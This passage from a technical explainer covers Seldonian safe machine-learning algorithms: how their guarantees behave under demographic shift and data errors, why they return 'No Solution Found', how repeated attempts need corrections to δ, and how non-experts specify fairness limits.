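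*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025), which addresses a problem similar to RobinHood's, argues that RobinHood is hard to apply to large data sets with many variables. It attributes this to the high-probability guarantee and the search method, which tries out policies without using gradients to find better ones. It also argues that the guarantee may force severe trade-offs between performance and fairness. The tutoring experiment, with 2,581 people and three possible actions, was much smaller than the problems this criticism concerns.

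## Does the guarantee hold when the population changes or the data are wrong?

A Seldonian guarantee covers only the population that the held-out data came from. A hospital might test a model on last year's patients to limit how often it wrongly clears someone. That limit is guaranteed for next year's patients only if they come from the same distribution.

### How a model that passes can break its limit

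Suppose a model wrongly clears 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, and the hospital will accept a rate of 10% overall.

| Share of patients who are older | Wrongly cleared overall | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8% | Yes |
| 50% | 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5% | No |

The hospital runs the safety test while 20% of its patients are older. If it finds 80 errors in 1,000 held-out records, the t-test bound is 9.4% and the model passes. Then a retirement community opens nearby, and half the patients are older. The model now wrongly clears one patient in eight, even though its error rate within each age group has not changed. A larger test would not have helped, because it would only have estimated the original 8% error rate more precisely.

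Fairness constraints can fail in the same way, though less obviously. The gap between Black and white people's rates can depend on the proportions of men and women within each race. It does not depend on how many people of each race there are, because each rate is an average within one race. Suppose a model predicts high income for 30% of white men, 22% of Black men, and 10% of women of either race. The racial gap is 8 points among men and zero among women. If half the people of each race are men, the overall gap is 4 points, which meets a 5-point limit, but if 80% are men, the gap is 6.4 points, which exceeds it.

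### Shifty

*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) extended the Seldonian approach to this problem. Its algorithms, called Shifty, need no data from the new population, but the user has to describe how that population's proportions might differ.

Let T be the attribute whose proportions change, such as age group. X stands for a person's features, Y for the true outcome and S for the attribute used to measure fairness. A prime marks the same quantities after the model goes into use. Demographic shift means that two conditions hold:

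- Pr(T = t) ≠ Pr(T′ = t) for at least one group t.
- Pr(X, Y, S | T = t) = Pr(X′, Y′, S′ | T′ = t) for every group t.

Under the second condition, next year's older patients resemble last year's in their symptoms, their rate of disease and everything else the test measures. Old records of older patients are therefore still good evidence about new ones, and Shifty only has to reweight them, much as importance sampling does. It multiplies each held-out measurement by

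φ(t) = Pr(T′ = t | ξ′) / Pr(T = t | ξ).

Here ξ is the condition that makes a record relevant to the constraint. If every record is relevant, the weight is the group's new share divided by its old share. When the share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%, each older patient's record gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each younger patient's gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the 80 errors are split evenly between the age groups, the new estimate is (40 × 0.625 + 40 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 12.5%, which is the correct rate for the new population.

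The calculation takes another step when the constraint applies to only some records. Suppose it limits errors among patients who have a tumor, and 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones have one. If the share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%, the share of tumor patients who are younger falls from 57% to 25%. The weights are then about 0.44 for younger patients with tumors and 1.75 for older ones. Shifty calculates these weights with Bayes' theorem, using the new proportions and the frequency of tumors in each group, which it estimates from the training data.

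The rest of the safety test is unchanged, but the weights make the measurements more variable. In the hospital example, the t-test margin grows from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points, so the bound is 15.1% and the algorithm returns No Solution Found.

A hospital will rarely know next year's proportions exactly, so Shifty also accepts a range for each group. It searches those ranges for the proportions that give the highest bound, and returns the model only if that bound is within the limit. With the same 1,000 records, the model would pass if the range for older patients went up to 23%, but fail if it went up to 24%.

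Taking the highest bound needs no correction for multiple tests, as long as the real proportions lie within the user's ranges. RobinHood's bound on the best tutorial needs no correction either.

In practice the guarantee is approximate, because Giguere and colleagues used a t-test and a numerical optimizer that may not find the exact maximum. The proof also assumes that the weights are exact, but Shifty has to estimate some of the quantities used to calculate them.

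### Experiments with Shifty

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Adult data, which describe 48,842 people in the 1994 US census. They used the records of Black and white people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The constraints limited unfairness by race, and the researchers changed the proportions of the sexes. In the first experiment, one sex fell from 32% of the population to 15%, and the researchers gave Shifty these figures in advance. They set δ to 0.05 and ran 25 trials at each of several sample sizes.

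The table shows how often each method's models broke the limit after the shift. RFLearn is a fairness method designed for changes in people's features.

| Method | Disparate impact (ratio of at least 0.8) | Demographic parity (gap of at most 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Shifty | Less than 5% of trials | Less than 5% of trials |
| Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian | Frequently | Frequently |
| Fairlearn | Every trial | Frequently |
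| Fairness Constraints | Every trial | Every trial |
| RFLearn | Every trial | Every trial |

The ordinary Seldonian algorithms met both limits in the original population, so the shift caused their failures. The methods that failed in every trial after the shift had also failed in every trial before it, so we can learn little about the shift from those results. Some failures were small. For example, RFLearn's models exceeded the demographic parity limit by 1.75 percentage points on average.

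Shifty's models were as accurate as those of the ordinary Seldonian algorithms and, with enough data, nearly as accurate as those of the most accurate method. Shifty needed slightly more data to return a model consistently.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave Shifty only a range for the smaller sex's share of the new population, 16% to 66%. For each model that any method returned, they chose the proportions within that range that made it most unfair. Shifty's models still met the limits, but those from the ordinary Seldonian algorithms often did not.

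The researchers also predicted whether the Brazilian students would have high grades, this time limiting unfairness by sex while the racial makeup of the students changed. In the test where Shifty was given the new proportions, the largest racial group fell from 87% to 60% of students and one of the smallest rose from 0.6% to 30%. Shifty's failure rate stayed within 5% for all five definitions of fairness. For equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive equality, however, it tended to return No Solution Found, which counts as a success. Every other method failed more than 5% of the time on those three.

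These experiments favored Shifty because it was the only Seldonian method that received information about the shift, and because the simulated shifts satisfied its assumptions exactly. The researchers chose such shifts so that they could attribute any excess failures to the algorithm, but the results cannot show how often real populations change in this way. The number of trials is also small, since 25 trials without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 11%. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, later tried to reproduce the experiments with the original code.

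### Changes that Shifty does not cover

The guarantee does not apply if the real proportions fall even slightly outside the user's ranges. In the second Adult experiment, the range for the less common sex began at 16.2%. The shift in the first experiment brought that sex's share to 15%, so a user who had supplied this range would have had no guarantee against that shift.

Even correct group proportions are not enough if the people within a group change. Suppose a new form of the disease is harder to detect in older patients, and the model's error rate for them rises from 20% to 35%. If older patients make up 20% of all patients, the same proportion as in the test, the overall error rate rises from 8% to 11%.

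Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, classify such changes by which part of the distribution moves:

| Type of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic shift | Proportions of groups | More women apply |
| Covariate shift | People's features | A recession lowers applicants' incomes |
| Label shift | Frequency of an outcome | A disease is more common in another region |
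| Concept shift | The relationship between features and outcomes | Patients respond differently to a medicine |

They write that most shifts in practice combine several types. Language software is especially vulnerable to shifts because nobody can list in advance every context people will use it in or every prompt they will send.

The choice of constraint affects which of these changes matter. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies cases where an outcome becomes more or less common within a group, but people with a given outcome have the same mix of characteristics as before. It proves that equalized odds carries over exactly but demographic parity may not. For example, a lender approves 90% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in each of two groups. If half of each group would repay, the lender approves 55% of each. If that share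 falls to 30% in one group, the lender approves 41% of that group. The error rates are still equal across the groups, but the approval rates now differ by 14 percentage points.

Luo and colleagues' method for learning fair data summaries has a similar partial protection. Its limit on the gap in predictions does not depend on the true outcomes, so it holds even if those change. But the proof assumes that the distribution of features and group memberships stays the same, and Luo and colleagues leave changes in that distribution to future work.

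### Guarantees against wider changes

Other researchers have tried to limit unfairness without specifying exactly what will change. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, start from a limit on how far the data within each group can move. If the unfairness can grow by at most L for each unit of movement, then

unfairness in use ≤ unfairness in the original population + L₁B₁ + L₂B₂,

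where B₁ and B₂ are the largest possible movements in the two groups. They also trained income classifiers on 2014 data from US states and applied them to 2018 data, where the classifiers could become both less fair and less accurate. A model can even cause such a change itself, for example if loan applicants adapt to its decisions.

Unlike Shifty, this formula allows for changes within groups, but someone still has to choose B₁ and B₂. A hospital can use population forecasts to estimate its future share of older patients, but it has no comparable source for how much the distribution of their symptoms might change.

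*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) gives a bound that protects against both shifts and sampling error. The bound is the worst result among all distributions within a chosen distance of the observed data, and it holds with high probability.

A wide set of possible changes can make such a bound too loose to be useful. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) shows this for sets defined by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. A set large enough to cover any group share from 10% to 90% also contains distributions in which the links between group, features and outcomes are badly distorted. The worst case then reflects those distortions instead of the change in group shares. Like Shifty, the paper's method avoids this by letting only the proportions vary.

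Unlike Shifty, this method tries to keep the overall rate of favorable predictions near a target, whatever share of the population each group makes up. Suppose a model gives a favorable prediction to 80% of one group and 40% of another. If π is the second group's share of the population, the overall rate is 0.8 − 0.4π, which falls from 80% to 40% as π rises from zero to one. The size of this drop equals the gap between the two groups' rates, so the method has to make that gap small. It trains 30 classifiers, each on data reweighted to a different group share, and combines them into a mixture that is accurate and keeps the overall rate close to the target.

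Taturyan and colleagues trained models on California residents and tested them in 11 other states, where the share of white residents varied. This is a more realistic test than a simulated shift. In every state, their method's overall rate stayed closer to the target than those of the comparison methods. The rate still varied somewhat, which they attribute to differences between states other than group proportions. The method loses some accuracy, most noticeably with demographic parity on the Adult data. Its guarantee is also weaker in form than a Seldonian one because, although the error terms shrink as the data grow, the algorithm does not withhold a model that fails a test at a chosen δ.

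### When the data are wrong

Errors in the data can invalidate the guarantee even if the population never changes. A safety test measures what the records contain, so an error that makes a model look safer will bias the result in the model's favor.

Mislabeled outcomes are the simplest case of wrong data. Suppose a model wrongly clears 12% of patients, but the hospital's records show a third of those patients as healthy because they were later diagnosed elsewhere. The recorded rate is 8%, and with 1,000 records the model will probably pass a 10% limit. More records would make the hospital more confident in the wrong figure. Barrainkua and colleagues note that equal opportunity and equalized odds assume unbiased outcome labels. Demographic parity compares how often each group receives a positive prediction and does not use outcomes, so mislabeling can make a model less accurate but can't hide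 a gap in those rates.

Even random errors in group labels can hide a gap between groups. Suppose two groups are the same size and the records put 10% of each in the other group. Each recorded group is then a 90:10 mixture, and the measured difference between them is a fifth smaller than the true one. A true gap of 6 percentage points looks like 4.8 points and can meet a 5-point limit.

Missing group labels shrink the sample if people omit them at random, and bias it otherwise. A lender might approve 50% of men, 48% of women who state their sex, and 36% of women who don't. If half the women state their sex, the recorded gap between men and women is 2 percentage points, but the true gap is 8.

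The formulas also assume that the records are independent. Suppose the hospital's 1,000 records are ten visits from each of 100 patients, and the model is either right on all of a patient's visits or wrong on all of them. The records then contain only as much information as 100 independent ones. If the model's true error rate is 12%, it would pass the t-test about 14% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for 1,000 independent records. The hospital can avoid this by treating each patient as one measurement. It should also keep all of a patient's visits on the same side of the split, or the model will be tested on patients whose records were used to train it.

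In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) found that a few corrupted records can undo the guarantee of some existing algorithms, and they proposed a more robust one. The paper's NeurIPS meta-reviewer suggested warning casual readers that a mathematical guarantee does not replace a field's safety requirements. A diabetes treatment, for example, would still need medical oversight.

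### Monitoring after release

Users can watch for some of these problems once a model is in use. Changes in group proportions are the easiest to detect, because the hospital knows a patient's age on arrival. If the share of older patients jumped from 20% to 50%, data from a few dozen patients would usually reveal it. A hospital that used Shifty could check whether the proportions were still within the specified ranges and retrain the model if they were not.

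A change within a group is harder to detect because the hospital has to find out which patients the model wrongly cleared. It would need the true outcomes of about 560 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 8% to 11% with a single test at the 5% level. If it followed up only 5% of patients, it would see about 11,200 patients before it had enough outcomes, and the model would wrongly clear about 1,230 of them. If the hospital tested repeatedly as outcomes came in, each test would have to be stricter to avoid false alarms.

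In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured repair and monitoring for models that sort users' requests by purpose and answer only when they appear reliable. As in a Seldonian safety test, a bound from held-out data had to show that at least 90% of the answers were correct. The researchers then increased the share of requests outside the models' scope to 30%.

| Response to the shift | Answers that were correct | Requests answered |
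|---|---|---|
| Reweighting with the exact new proportions | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Reweighting with estimated proportions | 86.7% | 68.7% |

Without repair, only 75.3% of answers were correct. Exact reweighting restored the required level, but the models answered fewer than half of the requests. With proportions estimated from data, the models fell short of the target.

The researchers also turned some of the models' confident correct answers into errors. Reweighting could not help, because the requests stayed the same. At a severity of 5%, retesting on newly labeled data raised the share of correct answers to 91.3%, but the models answered only about half of the requests. At 10%, no model passed the new test.

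The monitor labeled 5% of requests and checked for problems at 40 points. At 2.5% severity, it detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

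## How often does the algorithm refuse to return a model?

Refusal rates in published experiments range from 0% to 100%. The quasi-Seldonian grade predictors always returned a model, while the insulin algorithm never returned a policy when the limit was on high blood sugar. The rate depends on the amount of data, the statistical bound, how the algorithm searches for a candidate, and the limit, so users have to estimate it for their own problem.

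### Four causes of the same output

Suppose a hospital will accept a model that wrongly clears at most 10% of patients, with δ set to 0.05. Any of the following would end in No Solution Found:

| Cause | What happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | The model made no errors on 25 held-out patients, but even an exact bound is 11.3% | More records |
| Loose bound | The model made 75 errors on 1,000 patients, and the Hoeffding bound is 11.4% | A tighter bound (a t-test gives 8.9%) |
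| Poor candidate | The search chose a model with a 12% error rate and missed one with 6% | A better search or another type of model |
| Impossible limit | The hospital also required the model to clear half of all patients, and no model can do both | Better measurements or a different limit |

The last case needs the additional requirement because a model can always avoid wrongly clearing anyone by clearing nobody.

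Giguere and colleagues say the algorithm may refuse to return a model because there is too little data or because the constraints can't be satisfied. Their appendix also describes another possible cause, a loose bound. Several rates can change together when a population's makeup changes, but their software combines the intervals for these rates as if they were unrelated, so the combined interval can be much wider than necessary.

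The search method also affects how often the algorithm returns a model. The developers at Seldonian ML repeated the 2019 fairness comparison with gradient descent and logistic regression instead of the original search and linear classifier. They warn that these differences may change how much data the algorithm needs to reach its best rate of returning models.

When a test fails, the Seldonian ML toolkit returns only the value "False" and the text "NSF", so the output doesn't show which of these causes was responsible.

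### Data needed when no harm occurs

The easiest case for a safety test is a model that causes no harm in any held-out record. Even this model needs a minimum number of records to pass, which depends on the limit τ and on δ. Hoeffding's inequality requires

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2τ²).

An exact binomial test asks how likely a clean record would be if the true harm rate were τ. It requires

(1 − τ)ⁿ ≤ δ.

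With a 10% limit, the chance of 29 harmless cases in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, just below the permitted 5%.

| Limit on the harm rate | Exact binomial test | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 150 |
| 5% | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | about 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | about 30,000 | about 150 million |

The exact test needs about 3/τ cases, so making the limit τ ten times stricter takes ten times as much data, compared with a hundred times as much using Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality allows for measurements that vary as widely as their range permits, but measurements of a harm that occurs once in 10,000 cases vary very little. For rare harms, the choice of bound can determine whether a test is feasible.

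These are minimum numbers. A hospital that collected only 29 records would often get a refusal, because a single error would fail the test. A model with a true error rate of 1%, a tenth of the limit, would be refused 25% of the time, and one with a true error rate of 5% would be refused 77% of the time.

By the usual normal approximation, the hospital would need roughly 180 records to give a good model an 80% chance of passing if the true rate is 5%, 1,300 if it is 8%, and 5,400 if it is 9%. Halving the gap between the true rate and the limit roughly quadruples the data required. So even with thousands of records, the algorithm is likely to refuse to return a model when the best one available is only slightly better than the limit.

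### Refusals that more data does not cure

The refusal rate usually falls with more data, but it doesn't always reach zero. In the UMass tutorial on fitting a line with a mean squared error between 1.25 and 2.0, the algorithm returns nothing when data are scarce. As the sample grows, the share of runs that return a line rises, then levels off at around 80%.

How the algorithm chooses its candidate can explain this. The most accurate acceptable line lies at the lower limit, so the search moves as close to that limit as it can. Candidate selection doubles the safety test's margin, so the search stops when g measured on the candidate data is two margins below zero. The safety test then requires g on the held-out data to be at least one margin below zero, so the line passes only if its second measurement is no more than one margin worse than its first.

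More data makes both measurements more precise, but it also shrinks the margin by the same factor. The chance of passing therefore stays at about

Φ(z / √(1 + n₂/n₁)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of candidate and held-out records, z is the normal quantile for 1 − δ, and Φ converts the result to a probability. The tutorial sets δ to 0.1, so z is 1.28, and holds out 60% of the data, so n₂/n₁ is 1.5. The formula gives 79%, close to the plateau in the tutorial.

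Metevier and colleagues proved that RobinHood's refusal rate approaches zero as data grow. Whether the same is true of the tutorial algorithm is an open question, according to UMass. The approximation suggests that it is not true when maximizing accuracy pushes the candidate to the limit and the margin is only doubled. Tripling the margin would cut the refusal rate to about 5%. With a large sample, this would reduce accuracy only slightly, because the tripled margin would still be small.

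### How the data split affects refusals

UMass' *Safety Test* page uses 40% of the data for candidate selection and 60% for the safety test, a split it describes as arbitrary. Giguere and colleagues divided their data equally and suspect that better proportions exist.

With small samples, holding out more data for the test can let a model pass. Suppose the hospital has 200 records and uses Hoeffding's inequality with a 10% limit. Even a model that makes no errors on the test needs at least 150 test records to pass. If the hospital holds out 60% of its records, the test has only 120 and the algorithm must refuse every model. Holding out 80% raises that to 160, which is enough for a model without errors to pass.

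With large samples, the same change can increase refusals. The formula above gives these long-run rates for a candidate at the limit, with δ at 0.1 and a doubled margin:

| Share of data held out | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 13% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 60% | 21% |
| 80% | 28% |

A large held-out set allows a narrow margin, so candidate selection can choose a model closer to the limit. But it leaves little data for candidate selection, so the estimate of how close the model is to the limit is often wrong. Holding out less data avoids some of these errors but requires a wider margin, which usually makes the model less accurate.

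### Several constraints and small groups

Each additional constraint is another test the model must pass, so adding constraints makes refusal more likely. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has a 59% chance of passing all of them. With ten tests, the chance is 35%. The algorithm refuses less often than this if a model that passes one test is more likely to pass the others.

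Dividing δ among the constraints matters less. With five constraints, each gets a δ of 0.01, and the exact test for a 10% limit needs 44 harmless cases instead of 29. With 20 constraints, it needs 57.

Applying a limit to a small group can require much more data. Suppose the 10% limit must hold separately for a group that makes up 2% of patients. To get 29 cases from that group, the hospital needs about 1,450 held-out patients. If it holds out 60% of its data, it needs about 2,400 patients in total. If the limit covers only patients with a tumor, and 10% of the group has one, the total rises to about 24,000.

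Collecting more records from the smaller group is a more efficient way to fix this than collecting more from everyone. Suppose a test compares error rates of around 30% in groups of 9,800 and 200 people. Doubling the larger group reduces the standard error of the difference by less than 1%, while doubling the smaller group reduces it by 29%. If the constraint compares rates within groups, the hospital can sample more people from the small group, as long as it chooses them at random.

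### Attempts to reproduce Shifty's refusal rates

Shifty, which allows for changes in group proportions, appears to be the only Seldonian algorithm whose refusals outside researchers have examined in detail. Giguere and colleagues wrote that refusals are rare in practice. They attribute the main exceptions, three fairness constraints on the Brazilian student data, to strict limits. For example, they permitted a gap of 0.05 for equal opportunity, a quarter of the limit in the 2019 experiment on the same students.

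Small groups probably contributed to the refusals. In the test with known proportions, one racial group grew from 0.6% of students to 30%, so each of its records had a weight of 50. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the held-out data then carried about as much information as an unweighted sample one fifteenth the size. Another group made up 0.2% of the training population, but Giguere and colleagues allowed for it to reach 30% in the test with unknown proportions. About 40 of the 20,000 held-out students would then have had to represent 30% of the future population. Shifty refused more often in every experiment with unknown proportions than in the matching one with known proportions.

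*ReScience C*, a journal for replications of computational research, published two studies of Shifty in 2023. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the original code on the same data sets. The original paper presents its results only as graphs, which made exact comparison difficult, so Buchner and colleagues published their own raw results. They approximately reproduced the original results and found support for the fairness guarantee, but could not verify that Shifty loses no accuracy. They also found that some settings in the code differed from those in the paper. They had contacted the first author but received no reply.

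Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of “Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift”*, added a small neural network and a diabetes data set. In their code repository, they report that Shifty never returned an unfair model and was about 3% less accurate than the other fairness methods. They did not find enough evidence that more training data keeps Shifty from returning No Solution Found.

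These results are compatible, since an algorithm that often refuses can still keep its guarantee. But they make it less certain that a user with a large data set will get a model. In the original paper, Shifty usually returned models under disparate impact and demographic parity. The repository's experiments cover those two constraints, so the three strict ones cannot explain the disagreement.

The differences between the paper and the code are one possible explanation. Another is the search method, which doesn't use gradients and which Buchner and colleagues say needs more time, computing power and data. Chance may also contribute. Giguere and colleagues ran only 25 trials at each sample size, so a measured refusal rate of 20% has a standard error of 8 percentage points, which would make a modest trend hard to see.

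In 2026, Taturyan and colleagues compared their own method with Shifty. They gave Shifty a range of possible group proportions and tried a series of fairness limits. On Adult and on COMPAS, a data set used to predict reoffending, Shifty refused to return a model in up to five of the ten runs at a given limit. Ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since five refusals are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. On a larger census data set, with 80,000 training records, Shifty refused in only one run in 60.

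Shifty rarely refused to return a model on the census data, but the models it returned were not always useful. With a fairness limit of 0.01, its demographic parity models were 65% accurate in the test states, compared with 75% for ordinary models. Their rate of positive predictions was as much as 40 percentage points from the target, which suggests they gave most people the same prediction, an easy way to satisfy demographic parity.

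### Finding the cause of a refusal

Users can investigate a refusal without looking at the held-out results. The simplest check is to calculate the bound that a model with no errors would get on a held-out set of the same size. If that bound is above the limit, no model could have passed the test.

The user can check whether the limit is attainable by training a model on the candidate data to minimize harm, ignoring accuracy. If this model is well within the limit on records set aside from the candidate data, an acceptable model probably exists, and the original search may have missed it or given up too much safety for accuracy. If the harm remains above the limit, the limit may be unattainable, but the search could also have failed again, or another type of model might succeed.

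The user can also run the whole algorithm on samples of different sizes drawn from the candidate data. If the refusal rate falls steadily as the samples grow, the problem is probably a shortage of data, but if the rate levels off, the cause is probably the search or its margin. The user can compare several valid bounds on the candidate data to see whether a tighter one would help.

The held-out results would show more directly why the algorithm returned no model. A candidate with an error rate of 7.5% on 1,000 patients narrowly failed and might pass with a tighter bound, while an error rate of 30% means the candidate was bad. But if the user revises the model based on those results, the new version needs new test data.

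### What the user can do next

The user can keep the current system, but this can lead to more mistakes than using the rejected model. If doctors now wrongly clear 12% of patients and the rejected model would have wrongly cleared 8%, keeping the current system while doctors see another 1,000 patients means about 40 more mistakes. The hospital would not know this at the time, because the test had not established that the model was better.

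Collecting more data helps when the candidate is good but the bound is too wide. The hospital can move the old held-out records into the candidate data and use the new records for the next test.

Suppose the algorithm rejects a model because its Hoeffding bound is 11.4%, above the 10% limit. The hospital can still state, with 95% confidence, that this model wrongly clears at most 11.4% of patients, because the bound does not depend on the limit. If the hospital decides that 11.4% is medically acceptable, it can use the same model without another test. But if it reruns the algorithm with the looser limit, the search will probably choose a different model, and that counts as a new attempt.

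Raising δ after a failure weakens the guarantee. A hospital that keeps raising it until the model passes will accept every model, so the test gives no protection. If the hospital is willing to raise δ from 5% to 10%, its real chance of error is up to 10%, even when a model passes at 5%. Switching to another formula causes a similar problem. If the hospital accepts a model that passes either of two tests, each with a 5% chance of error, the combined chance of error can reach 10%.

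### Why repeated attempts need a correction

A user can also change the model or the random starting point and try again with new data, but δ covers only one attempt. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe model, the chance that at least one of k attempts does so is

1 − 0.95ᵏ.

The probability that at least one unsafe model passes is 23% for five attempts and 51% for 14. If one does, a user who stops at the first pass would be using an unsafe model.

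These figures describe the worst case, in which every candidate is just over the limit. A t-test on 1,000 records would pass a model with a 12% error rate about 0.02% of the time, so 14 such candidates would produce an unsafe pass in about 0.3% of cases. But the user doesn't know how bad the candidates are, so a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

The simplest remedy is to decide on a maximum number of attempts and divide δ among them. With ten attempts and an overall δ of 5%, each test gets 0.5%, which makes it a little stricter. The exact test for a 10% limit then needs 51 harmless cases instead of 29. With 1,000 records, a t-test would allow 78 errors instead of 85.

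If the user can't set a maximum number of attempts, attempt i can get δ/(i(i + 1)). With an overall δ of 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. However many attempts the user makes, these shares never add up to more than 5%.

Dividing δ by the number of attempts can even make it valid to reuse the same held-out data, provided the user stops at the first pass, learns nothing from earlier tests except that they failed, and keeps the held-out records out of every later search. Each new candidate then depends only on the candidate data and the earlier failures, so it can't be tailored to the held-out records. It therefore helps if the software returns only "NSF" when a test fails. If it also printed the bound or the errors, the user could adjust the next model to fit the test, and dividing δ would no longer be enough.

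A hospital that wants to retest one fixed candidate as new patients arrive can use a confidence sequence. This is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The hospital can check after every patient and stop as soon as the bound falls below the limit. The bounds are looser than the bound for a single planned test, but the hospital doesn't have to guess how many patients it will need.

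All of these corrections require counting every attempt. If five teams at the hospital each try four models and the hospital uses whichever passes, it has made 20 attempts, even if each team reports only four.

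## What happens when the user states the wrong limit?

A safety test checks a model against the limit the user wrote, which may not be what the user wanted. If the written limit leaves out an important harm, a Seldonian algorithm can return a model that causes that harm without violating its guarantee.

In 2017, Thomas and colleagues wrote that an "unskilled user" could easily apply their algorithm for choosing treatments and other actions, provided the user could define what counts as undesirable. No published study seems to have tested this claim. The only toolkit users that Hoag and colleagues mention are computer science graduate students, not the non-experts the toolkit is meant for, and the paper does not report what the students said. The best evidence comes from studies of other tools.

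### Can non-experts specify a limit?

Mandel, Best and colleagues (2019) ran the closest thing to a user study in *Let's Keep It Safe*. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job site, when an AI tutor could safely show a hint in a children's math game. Education experts had written each hint for one situation, and it could mislead a child in another. The researchers then checked how many of the situations the workers marked as safe were actually safe.

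| Task | Share of "safe" answers that were right |
|---|---|
| Judge one situation at a time | 27% |
| The same, with almost three times as much training | 25% |
| The same, with trick questions to screen out careless workers | 61%, then 30% and 24% in later experiments |
| Trick questions, plus a written reason for every "safe" answer | 87%, then 73% |
| Write a general rule using drop-down menus | 41% |

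Requiring reasons worked best, but the two figures are based on only 15 and 11 answers. The menus most resemble the toolkit's blocks. Rules from seven workers marked 1,246 situations as safe, but 59% of the sample the researchers checked were unsafe. The workers had little at stake, and the researchers suspected that some were bots, so a hospital's own staff would probably do better. Still, people can write a bad rule with an interface they find usable.

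Fairness limits are also hard to understand. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, explained one fairness rule for hiring to each of 349 people and tested them on it. The average score was 53%. Most of the original questions had only two possible answers, so people would have scored almost as well by guessing. Their confidence in their understanding was unrelated to their scores. The hardest rule was equal opportunity stated in terms of qualified applicants who receive no offer, which is close to how the toolkit states it.

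An earlier survey by the same researchers covered only demographic parity, and its 147 participants did better, averaging 6.2 correct answers out of 9. But when Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States for *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024), only 1,533 of the 4,000 answered at least half of the comprehension questions correctly.

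### Which limits do people choose?

Among the people who passed that check, preferences depended mainly on country. The most common choice was equalized odds in China and equal opportunity in Japan and the United States. In France, it was selecting the same number of people from each group, regardless of group size. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that French affirmative-action policies may explain this, but also that people may have picked the easiest definition or answered at random.

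In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) analyzed the choices of 26 people without AI expertise who used an interactive tool to decide what would make a credit-rating model fair. Participants chose which characteristics to protect, a fairness definition for each, and a tolerance. They protected six characteristics on average, including some that the law does not cover, such as whether an applicant had a telephone.

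None of the 26 people chose demographic parity. The most popular definition was counterfactual fairness, under which a person's rating must stay the same if only the protected characteristic changes. It is not one of the Seldonian toolkit's five ready-made definitions. Twenty people used different definitions for different characteristics, and many combined definitions to make their own.

These preferences may not hold for other decisions or when people are asked differently. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) found that people judging loan decisions tended to prefer dividing money in proportion to applicants' likelihood of repaying. Sasaki et al. cite a US study in which most people chose demographic parity for predicting crime and skin cancer.

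Participants in the credit study also wanted strict limits. For the four most common pairings of a characteristic with a standard definition, the average tolerance was between 3.2% and 6%, compared with the 10% or 20% that experts often use. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), a similar study of 18 people, the average tolerance for gaps between groups was 9.3%, and no two people gave all the same answers.

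Neither study asked people to weigh a strict tolerance against the data it would require. Suppose a bank limits the gap between two groups' error rates, sets δ to 0.05 and uses Hoeffding's inequality. Even if the observed gap is zero, the model needs about 220 relevant cases per group to pass with a tolerance of 20%, and about 3,500 with a tolerance of 5%. Both studies used a data set of only 1,000 people, so with a tolerance of 5% the algorithm would have had to return No Solution Found.

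A strict limit can also reject a system that makes fewer mistakes than the people now doing the work. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) asked staff at a Copenhagen radiology department what error rate they would accept from a person or an AI diagnosing knee osteoarthritis. The average answer from 44 people was 11.3% for a person and 6.8% for an AI. In earlier research, the error rate was 10% to 14% for people and 13% for the department's AI tool. A limit of 6.8% would reject a new tool with a 9% error rate and leave the work to people who make more mistakes. Setting the limit relative to current practice avoids this problem.

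Patients' views differ too. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, women were much less willing to accept missed cancers from an AI than from a radiologist. But in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, eye patients cared much more about the error rate and a second check than about whether a human or an AI made the decision.

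### Translating plain language into a limit

Language models could translate users' plain-language limits into formal expressions. Most research on this concerns rules about the order of events, such as "after an alarm, the pump must stay off until someone resets it", written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language that software can check. No one appears to have published an error rate for translating plain language into Seldonian constraints, which limit averages and rates, so the following results are only a rough guide.

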